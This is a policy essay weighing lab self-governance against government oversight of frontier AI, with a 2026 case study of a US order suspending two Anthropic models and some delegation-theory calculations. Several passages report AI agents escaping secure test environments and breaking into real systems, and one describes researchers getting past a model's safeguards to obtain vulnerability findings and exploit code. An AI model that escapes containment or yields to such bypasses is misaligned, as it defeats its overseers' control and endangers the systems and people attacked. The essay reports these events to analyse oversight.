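Even a company that spends the right amount on safety can have accidents, so the incidents do not prove that these labs spent too little. OpenAI's response is stronger evidence, because it added its expensive monitoring afterwards when it could have done so earlier. The accident it learned from did, in Amodei's words, "minimal" economic damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.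 Lessons from an accident of that size would come too late for the victims, and compensating them could bankrupt the lab.

OpenAI's first pause did not end the problem either. Fortune reported in late September that the company was pausing training for a second time after agents had again escaped from a secure test environment.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood the dangers feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were.

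The report undermines the idea that a lab has one interest and one opinion. Supporters of self-direction who argue that labs know best may be thinking of what researchers know, but managers make the final decision. The report's anonymous sources may not represent the whole staff, since worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Executives may also have good reasons for a decision that a researcher dislikes.

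Both companies replied to Mills. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and it had already delayed part of one model's training to improve security. Anthropic paused general releases within a week after the article appeared, so its managers were at least willing to act on the kind of worry Mills described.

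Some employees and outside researchers have discussed keeping the strongest models inside the companies permanently. Anthropic said this would not be a solution by itself, because "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use also serves a lab's competitive interest better than public safety. The lab gets help with its research while the public and its rivals learn less about the model, and many of the agents that escaped in 2026 were running on unreleased models.

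### The most and least careful labs

Most of the evidence of restraint comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, but self-direction also lets every other lab decide for itself. By December 2025, twenty companies had promised to publish a safety framework. The twelve frameworks that METR compared differed on some basic points.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | Tests designed to find a model's full abilities | Set times for testing |
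|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No | No |

METR compared documents, and a company with a thin policy may still be careful in practice. Some of these companies also build less powerful models than others, so they have less need for a detailed policy. The entry for Anthropic describes an older version of its policy, which still included the commitment to pause. Even so, xAI, whose chief executive publicly supported the slowdown in September 2026, had a framework that set no conditions for halting development and no schedule for tests.

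The incentives discussed above tend to be weakest at the least cautious labs. A small company has less to lose. A company that is behind has to choose between catching up quickly and being careful, and a company whose leaders doubt that a catastrophe is possible expects no loss from one. A lab's own interest may be enough to make a rich, worried market leader fairly careful, but it may also lead a struggling competitor to gamble.

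In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but he was suspicious even of Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could preserve its lead. His objection applies to letting Anthropic choose the pace for the whole industry, not to the value of Anthropic's own precautions.

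One lab's precautions cannot make up for another's carelessness. The careless lab might become more dangerous if customers moved to it while the careful one held back. Anthropic accepts this in its current policy, which recommends that third parties decide which frontier developers must make a case that their systems are safe and whether each case is good enough. When Anthropic paused its general releases in November, no rule required any other lab to do the same.

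## Whether agencies are likely to get it wrong

A government can hold every lab to the same rule, which Anthropic could not do by pausing its own releases. Whether this lowers the risk depends on how well officials choose the rule. Labs' weak incentives to reduce risk do not make agencies competent, and critics could cite many of the US government's actions in 2026 as evidence of incompetence.

### Where agency errors come from

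An agency can go wrong because it doesn't understand the problem, because its officials want something other than lower risk, or because it is slow to correct a mistake.

An agency with too few specialists can easily write guidance by repeating what labs tell it, which carries over their blind spots, or by asking for things a non-specialist can check, such as signed forms. More money helps, but slowly, because labs want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more.

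Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees, tends to make rules lenient for established companies and sometimes harsh for newcomers. It can happen without bribery, because officials depend on companies for information, talk to them often and may hope to work for them later.

Fear of blame usually makes officials too strict. If an official clears a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital, everyone will know who cleared it, but nobody will trace a flaw the hospital never found to an official's decision to block the model that would have found it. Politicians can also use an agency to reward friends or punish opponents, and then its decisions may have nothing to do with danger.

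All of these errors last longer because agencies are slow to correct them. Reversing a rule means admitting a mistake, and the legal steps that prevent hasty rules, such as public comment, also make bad rules slower to fix.

### A small centre without a permanent director

CAISSI, the US centre that tests frontier models and writes guidance, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Assuming each specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 25 people, or about four for each of the six companies that signed the September accord. They would also have to write guidance and study Chinese models. Computing is a much smaller problem than finding people who can design difficult tests, since UK AISI's attempts on its hardest test network typically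 cost a few hundred dollars each.

The centre's low funding is a choice that Congress could reverse, and some legislators have tried to. Representative Jay Obernolte said the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He and Representative Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would authorise that amount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a dispute over overriding state AI laws left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. In June, other lawmakers tried to add money for the centre to a separate bill, but a procedural rule blocked their amendments.

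Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Burns had the inside knowledge of labs that Anthropic, in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, had expected an agency's staff to lack. He lasted four days, according to Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, who wrote to the Commerce Secretary that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic (Khanna, 2026). The department said it had selected someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring process, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

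Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has since also served as the centre's acting director. Whatever the department's motive in April, the centre lost the kind of specialist it most needed, and then had no permanent leader during the summer when agents from several labs broke into real systems.

An agency that hires researchers who have just left a lab gains their knowledge of how the lab works, but it also risks capture, because they may share the lab's assumptions or want to go back. Refusing to hire them protects the agency from capture but leaves it knowing less about the labs.

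Accepting help from labs creates a similar problem. In June, Anthropic offered government testers significant computing power, technical staff to work beside them, and evaluations and tools they could use on other companies' models. A centre with $10 million can do far more testing with this help than without it. But officials who rely on a lab for their equipment have a reason not to upset it, and tools that Anthropic builds will test for the dangers Anthropic has thought of. This could lead to capture even if everyone means well.

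### What the centre stopped publishing

In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal story that relied on unnamed sources. On June 26, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. Budd (2026) supported a larger role for the National Security Agency but argued that open findings help other researchers and developers.

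The centre continued to publish some work, although ABC News reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, a month after the reported instruction. It found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as good at hacking as an American model released in February. NIST also lists an assessment of the next model in the series, the ten practices on agent incidents, and a November draft on measuring uplift, the amount that a model adds to a user's abilities.

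Some of what disappeared matters little for catastrophic risk. Khanna complained in August that the centre no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack*, 2026). Censorship in a chatbot is unlikely to cause mass casualties, but the omission is still a bad sign because officials who can drop one kind of finding without explanation could drop another.

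Publication also helps people catch an agency's errors. If the centre tests a safeguard badly and publishes its method, an outside researcher can point out the flaw. Otherwise, the error may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Agencies have good reason to keep some details secret, since a precise account of what a model can attack would help attackers. But UK AISI publishes scores and descriptions of its tests without explaining how to repeat the attacks.

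### Reporting to the White House

In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

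Critics feared that the White House might change or soften the centre's findings to please technology companies. The informality makes this harder to detect because a request made in conversation may leave no record. If an official has to approve a report in writing, a congressional committee can later ask for the draft and the approved version and compare them.

Others replied that being close to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since a lab can ignore an obscure office inside a standards institute more easily than it can ignore the president's staff. Kratsios, one of the centre's new overseers, had also told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, FedScoop reported.

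The money depends on Congress, however, and in November the centre was still receiving $10 million. Greater weight would also make bad advice as influential as good advice. The arrangement makes the specialists' work more useful if the White House passes on what they found, but if it overrules them and presents the result as a technical finding, labs and the public will trust that result more than they should. Outsiders can't tell which is happening without the specialists' own reports.

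### The June executive order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that gave several agencies 60 days to develop a system for reviewing frontier models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The agencies had to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

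The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners, who would use their early access to protect important systems such as power grids. The order stated that nothing in this part authorised mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

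These provisions deal with hacking and don't require tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it would escape from its developer. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, so the body with the broadest experience of testing models for the public doesn't set the threshold.

The length of the review window may reflect industry influence. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that companies argued a longer review would slow their releases.

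That alone doesn't prove capture, because the companies may have been right. The government reviews the model before trusted partners get it, so a 90-day review could also have kept it from the people who repair software. Thirty days is probably enough to run an existing test, but not to build one like UK AISI's hardest, which took five months to build. If a new model has an ability nobody planned for, officials may have time to notice it but not to measure it properly.

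### A framework that nobody outside could read

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August, and CBS News reported that it was still secret on September 10. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records about the framework, reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

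More than two dozen organisations asked Trump to release the framework. They included the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree about regulation. In a letter published by ARI (2026), they accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. A small lab can't prepare for a review without knowing what the reviewers want, which a large lab can ask them.

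Secrecy is an especially serious fault in guidance because only the few companies that have seen it can benefit, and they were probably already among the more careful ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another fault in the design. The NSA helps set the standard and its director then decides which models meet it, so no outside specialist can catch an error. The executive order also gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The article recommends outside assessors and published criteria, with the government still making the final decision.

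The gap in the criteria makes political use possible. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly grant the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. The think tank opposes Trump on most issues and offers no evidence that this has happened, but a public list of criteria would let people rule it out.

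### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it to find and repair software flaws. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak.

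Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Their method got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, three days after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but did not explain the specific concern. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

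The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The company objected that a narrow bypass was a poor reason to recall a product, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

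Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read the Amazon research and agreed with Anthropic, writing, "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). She thought the researchers had obtained help that defenders need, and that the government had hurt its own side. Her opinion is useful because she works outside Anthropic, although the company chose to show her the paper.

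The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* gives the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately by letter that it needs a licence for an export. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to particular buyers in China, but it had not previously used one to bar every foreigner from a product.

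On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Anthropic had also worked with officials on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, an older, less capable model answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISSI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

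The department withdrew the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

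### Whether the order lowered the risk

Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. They had heard that someone could get around the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and they could not immediately know how much damage the flaw allowed. If criminals had been able to unlock all the model's abilities, investigating for a few days might have taken too long. An early shutdown is also much easier to reverse than a successful attack on a power grid. The order led to a better safeguard within weeks, and Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its future models.

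The improved safeguard may have prevented very little harm, however. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Suppose 1,000 criminals try the reported technique and the new classifier stops 990 of them. It has hindered only those who can't get the same answer from another model, so if one in ten can't, it has hindered 99 criminals rather than 990.

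The order was also poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal can exploit a flaw in a safeguard as well as a foreign criminal can, so barring users by nationality would have left part of the risk in place even if Anthropic had been able to do it. Mythos 5 was open only to vetted organisations and already had fewer safeguards by design, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave those organisations little they didn't already have. But the order still took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it for defence.

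Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. The article argues that shutting out foreign allies and their AI safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis, and that restricting a model around its release does not slow the development of the next one.

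The shutdown may also discourage people from reporting problems. Ma reported a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that labs might keep more models to themselves and be less willing to discuss possible weaknesses with the government. Suppose a lab finds ten weaknesses a year and goes from reporting all of them to reporting only the three worst. Officials would see fewer warnings and might think safety had improved. This harm could easily outweigh the benefit of one better classifier, though it would take months to appear and be hard to measure.

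Political motives are also possible. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security wrote that it was unclear why the government had singled out this company. Even the Center for American Progress allowed that the action might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But the government gave the public almost no information to judge by. After lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. He did not say which test the model had failed in June or passed two weeks later.

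Most of the favourable facts about Anthropic's safeguards come from Anthropic, which had a product to defend. The public knows CAISI's verdict only through the company's announcement. If the centre did find both sets of safeguards extraordinarily strong, its own finding weakens the case for the original order. Results for each set against the same attacks, including some that Anthropic had not seen, would be useful because a classifier trained on one known technique can block it almost perfectly and still miss a slightly different one.

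Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, so it could also have checked whether anyone used the technique for a real attack between June 9 and June 12. The organisations that lost Mythos 5 could report how many serious flaws they left unrepaired because of the shutdown. The government could compare how many weaknesses labs disclosed to it, and how quickly, before and after June. The order probably lowered the risk if criminals had been using the technique, defenders lost little and labs kept reporting as before. Nobody has published enough of this information to say whether it did.

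The dispute usefully prompted Anthropic to begin drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would have scored low on the first measure, since other models could do the same things. Officials could use a shared scale to decide when a flaw is serious enough to justify a shutdown. But the companies writing the scale are the ones officials would judge by it, so someone outside those companies should check where they set the limits.

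### The request that limited GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still under restrictions. On June 26, OpenAI delayed the public release and offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said it did this at the government's request. Sobhan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

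The request was gentler than the June 12 order because nobody lost a product they were already using, and the partners could try the model before the public did. Anthropic had voluntarily released Mythos Preview in much the same way in April. The government was therefore asking one lab to take a precaution that another had already found workable, which is one of the more promising uses of guidance.

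OpenAI complied two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argues that this threat made the system "voluntary" in name only, and that the government had in effect begun to license models. Officials had not needed to threaten OpenAI openly, because a lab that believes refusing a request may lead to an order will treat the request as an order.

The request also came without published criteria. Nobody outside the talks knows what officials learned during the 12 days, or whether the partners found and repaired anything. The delay may have been worth it if they did, but if officials only needed time to decide what they thought, the public waited without any reduction in risk. Either way, other labs can't learn from the decision because they don't know what satisfied the government.

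### Faults of agencies and faults of this design

Some of these problems would affect any agency. Elected politicians appoint its leaders and set its budget, so it can never be completely independent of them. It shouldn't be, if voters are to have a say in how much risk is acceptable. Its officials will fear blame for approving a system that causes a disaster more than blame for a delay. And if it deals with hacking or biological weapons, it will have to keep some of the reasons for its decisions secret.

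But many of the faults in 2026 were the result of choices. Congress could have given the centre more money. The law could give its director a fixed term, so that an administration would need a stated reason to remove one after a few days. It could also require the centre to publish its findings, without the dangerous details, and the Commerce Department to explain its orders to someone outside the department. UK AISI is about as young as the American centre, has roughly eight times the money and has even disclosed an accident in its own testing, so a government body in this field need not be underfunded or secretive. But UK AISI has no power to block a release, and it might behave differently if it did.

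The mistakes came from the Commerce Department's leaders, who sent the June 12 order under an export law, and not from the centre's specialists. The centre's known part in the case was testing the safeguards. Its guidance that year was more careful. While it had no permanent director, it worked with NSA and CISA to write ten sensible practices on agent incidents. That document gives little reason to expect foolish advice from an agency, but the June 12 order gives more reason to fear that a government will misuse its power to compel.

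The centre's draft on uplift addresses the main question in the Fable dispute, which was how much the bypass added to what people could already do. With an agreed way to measure this, officials might have known within days whether they had a serious problem. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on November 24, more than five months after the order, with 90 days for comment. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow by about half during the comment period.

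The Commerce Department, by contrast, reversed its order in 18 days. One official could issue and withdraw the order without consulting the public, which allowed both the quick reversal and the bad decision. A slower process is less likely to produce a worldwide shutdown over a minor flaw, but it may leave bad guidance in place for longer. That delay is less of a problem for advice than for an emergency order, since a lab that finds a mistake in a draft can ignore it in the meantime.

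Denying an agency formal power did not keep the government out of these decisions. Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, his administration cut off access to two models worldwide. Officials used an export law because they had no law for dangerous models, and there was no public standard for what made a model safe. A government that fears a catastrophe will probably intervene even if legislators haven't prepared for it, so keeping an agency weak may lead to cruder intervention rather than leave the decision to the labs.

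## A model for choosing who decides

Labs usually know more than officials about their own AI models, but they have reasons to take fewer precautions than the public would want. In economics, the delegation problem is how much freedom to give such an expert. Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977, according to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. In his basic version, it is best to let the expert choose within a limit. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) notes that economists have used this result to explain spending caps for managers and price ceilings set by regulators.

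### A fixed rule, a free lab and a floor

Suppose that the right level of precaution for a new AI model is a number between 0 and 10, with every number equally likely. The lab can see the number but prefers a level that is lower by b, because it would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe and is racing its rivals. The agency knows only the range. The loss is the square of the gap between the level the lab adopts and the right level, so a gap of 4 is four times as bad as a gap of 2. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes Holmström's example in similar terms, except that his range runs from 0 to 1 and his expert wants more instead of less.

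If the agency imposes one level on every AI model, its best choice is 5, the middle of the range. The average loss is then the variance of a uniform distribution over the range, 10²/12, or about 8.33. A free lab always chooses a level that is b too low, so its loss is b², which is 4 if b is 2 and 16 if b is 4. The free lab does better than the fixed rule when b is below about 2.9, the square root of 8.33.

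A floor can do better than both. Suppose b is 2 and the agency requires a level of at least 2. When the right level is 7, the lab wants 5 and the floor makes no difference. When the right level is 3, the lab wants 1 but has to do 2, so the loss falls from 4 to 1. The drawback is that a floor can require unnecessary precautions. When the right level is 0.5, the lab has to do 1.5 more than it should.

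To find the best floor, call it f. It binds whenever the lab would rather do less than f, which happens when the right level is below f + b. In those cases the loss is the squared gap between f and the right level. In all other cases it is b². Averaging over the whole range gives:

average loss = [(f³ + b³)/3 + (10 − f − b) × b²] / 10

The average loss changes at a rate of (f² − b²)/10 as f rises. The loss falls until f reaches b and then rises, so the best floor is b. At that floor, the average loss is b² − 2b³/15, which is 2.93 if b is 2 and 7.47 if b is 4.

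Ball and Gao give a more general condition, stated for a cap instead of a floor. The best limit equals the average right level among the cases where it binds. A floor of 2 meets this condition because it binds when the right level is between 0 and 4, and those levels average 2.

The lab has less freedom as b grows. When b reaches 5, the best floor is 5 and the lab never wants to exceed it, so the floor becomes the fixed rule. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) found in *Optimal delegation* that, under other assumptions, a simple range of permitted choices is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. They applied their results to the regulation of a monopolist with private information.

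The b² figures allow the lab's level to fall below 0 when the right level is very low. If that is impossible, a free lab loses 3.47 or 11.73 instead, and the floor still does better.

### What a lab will admit

The agency could also ask the lab how dangerous its model is and then set the level of precautions itself. But a lab that wants fewer precautions has a reason to understate the danger, and the agency knows this.

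Suppose b is 2 and the lab can report either moderate or severe danger. The agency requires a level of 4.5 after a moderate report and 9.5 after a severe one. A lab whose model needs a level of 8 prefers 6, which is closer to 4.5 than to 9.5, so it reports moderate danger. It reports severe danger only when the right level is above 9. Each requirement is the average right level given the report, so the agency is responding as well as it can. Its average loss is 6.08, which is lower than under the fixed rule but higher than when the lab is left free. If b is 4, the lab would always report moderate danger, so the agency would learn nothing.

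| Who decides | Average loss if b is 2 | Average loss if b is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency, with a fixed rule at 5 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| The agency, after hearing the lab's report | 6.08 | 8.33 |
| The lab alone | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| The lab, above a floor set at b | 2.93 | 7.47 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, similarly concluded that handing control to a better-informed agent is better than asking what the agent knows, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the uncertainty. An agency can do better than just asking the lab by running its own tests on the AI model, since it then depends less on the lab's word.

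Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off unless the conflict is extreme. One likely reason is that a lab facing a veto will propose whatever it expects the agency to approve, so its proposals reveal less of what it knows.

In an extreme conflict, a lab might want the fewest precautions allowed, however dangerous its model is. It would then always do exactly what the floor requires, so the floor would act as a fixed rule. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) shows that letting such an agent choose within a range makes no use of the agent's knowledge. A veto works better in that case.

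### How accurate the agency has to be

No lab will tell an agency its value of b, so officials would have to guess. If b is 2, any floor below 4 gives a lower average loss than no floor, so officials can set the floor almost twice as high as they should and still do some good. If b is 4, the same is true of any floor below about 7.8. In this example, a floor that is too low is never worse than no floor, though it might give the public false assurance.

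Guessing b too low is slightly worse than guessing it too high. If officials prepare for a b of 4 and the true figure is 2, the loss is 4.00 instead of 2.93. If they prepare for 2 and the true figure is 4, the loss is 8.80 instead of 7.47. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies someone who knows the largest bias the agent might have but not how likely each right answer is. In that setting, the best rule is the one designed for the largest possible bias, and it includes some randomness.

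Labs also differ. A floor of 2 would increase the loss at a perfectly careful lab, with a b of 0, by an average of 0.27 because of unnecessary precautions. It would reduce the loss at a careless lab, with a b of 4, by 7.2. Even with four perfectly careful labs and one careless one, the floor would prevent far more loss than it added.

An agency might instead try to offer terms tailored to each lab. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, found that when the person in charge is sufficiently averse to large losses, it is best to give every agent the same discretion. An agency worried about catastrophe is probably that averse, which is a reason to set the same floor for all labs.

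### What advice can achieve

A lab can ignore a floor that is only advice. If it already knows the right level and prefers less, advice changes nothing and the loss stays at b².

Advice can help a lab that is unsure, even if the agency knows no more than the lab does. Suppose b is 2 and the lab's estimate of the right level has a typical error of 2, so the variance is 4. A lab that acts on this estimate loses 4 from its bias and 4 from its errors, or 8 in total, which is hardly better than the fixed rule. If the agency offers an equally accurate estimate with unrelated errors, and the lab averages the two, the variance falls to 2 and the total loss to 6. Even perfect advice would not remove the loss of 4 from bias.

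Labs also have to work to find out how dangerous a model is, whereas the expert in Holmström's example already knows. Ball and Gao point out that someone with little control over a decision has little to gain from learning more about it. If an agency dictated every precaution, labs might therefore do less testing.

Ball and Gao found that if the agent's bias is small, it can be best to forbid the choice the agent would make without investigating. A lab that hasn't tested its model might settle for a medium level of precaution. If the rules allowed only lighter or heavier precautions, the lab would do worse by guessing and would have more reason to run the tests.

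Banning compromises can also help when there are only a few possible right answers. Suppose a model either can help someone make a pandemic virus, in which case the right level is 10, or can't, in which case it is 0. Left to choose freely, a lab with a b of 2 would choose 8 for the dangerous model. If the agency allows only 0 or 10, the lab will choose 10, because it is closer to 8. It will still choose 0 for the other model, so it gets both right. This works only while b is below 5, since a more biased lab would choose 0 every time.

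Anesi and Seidmann show that the best rule in such cases must generally exclude some compromises. They compare this rule to a judge's instruction that jurors may convict only on a charge they agree the evidence supports, which stops them from settling on a lesser crime that the defendant did not commit. The capability thresholds in safety frameworks are somewhat similar, because a model that crosses one needs the whole set of safeguards.

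### When too little precaution is much worse

Squared error treats doing 2 too little and doing 2 too much as equally bad. For catastrophic risk, too little is usually far worse. Suppose a shortfall causes ten times the loss of an excess of the same size. The best fixed rule then rises from 5 to 7.6, with an average loss of 19.2. A free lab with a b of 2 has a loss of 40, so it now does much worse than the fixed rule, which it beat before. The best floor for that lab is 6.3, with a loss of 17.8, only slightly better than the fixed rule.

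If b is 4, a free lab loses 160, and the best floor is the fixed rule. The lab's knowledge is worth less in this version because the lab mostly uses it to avoid unnecessary precautions, which now matter much less than a shortfall. A free lab would do better than the fixed rule only if it came within about 1.4 of the right level.

The result depends on the lab's bias staying the same as the stakes rise. A lab that fears a catastrophe may move closer to the right level of precaution on its own. Excessive precautions can also increase the risk, as may have happened in June 2026, when the government's order took Mythos 5 away from people who were repairing software. A tenfold penalty for shortfalls is too high where delay leaves defenders exposed.

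### When guidance recommends the wrong thing

The example has only one kind of precaution, so officials can ask for too much or too little of it but can't ask for the wrong kind. If a lab with a b of 2 has to spend 2 on a useless test and takes the money from useful precautions, it falls 4 short of the right level and the loss rises from 4 to 16. If the lab pays for the test from other funds, the loss stays at 4, so the harm comes from the cut in useful precautions.

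An agency that doesn't know which precautions work could set the total amount of safety work and let the lab decide how to divide it. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* gives an example with two actions and a fairly large bias, where the best rule fixes the sum of the two actions and leaves the mix to the agent. An agency might require a lab to use a certain share of its computing power for safety, and let the lab divide it between containing AI agents and testing for biological risk. A lab that wants to do less safety work overall may have no particular reason to choose a bad mix, but it might prefer precautions that customers can see, or count ordinary product testing as safety work.

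### Agencies with aims of their own

The calculation assumes that officials want the right level of precaution. If an agency afraid of blame set the floor at 7, the average loss for a fairly careful lab, with a b of 2, would be 12.1, three times the loss from leaving that lab free. For a careless lab, with a b of 4, even this very poor rule would reduce the loss, from 16 to 12.3.

In *Allocating Law-Making Powers* (2007), Grajzl and Murrell find that self-regulation does better relative to government regulation when politics is polarised or populist, or when people are unsure how institutions will carry out a rule. All three conditions seem to apply to the United States in 2026. But Grajzl and Murrell measured general economic efficiency, which gives no special weight to catastrophes.

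An agency also has to keep to its own limits. *Relational delegation*, by Alonso and Matouschek, examines a person in charge who can only partly commit to a rule. For small biases, a threshold is still best. Leaving the decision entirely to the agent can be best only if that person's power to commit is weak enough. A lab that expects more sudden orders like the one against Fable 5 has less reason to trust a floor, and the argument for leaving the lab alone becomes stronger.

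### When any of five labs can release

Adding labs changes the comparison even if each one is careful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who can each take a step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone but judge the step differently. Whoever has the most optimistic estimate will act, so the group acts too often, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is the release of European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have released them, and it took only one, Thomas Austin, who expected them to do little harm.

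If each of N labs has a probability p of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five labs, each with a 5 percent error rate, the chance that all of them get it right is 0.95^5, or 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance of at least one dangerous release. With ten labs, that chance rises to 40 percent, even though each lab's error rate is the same.

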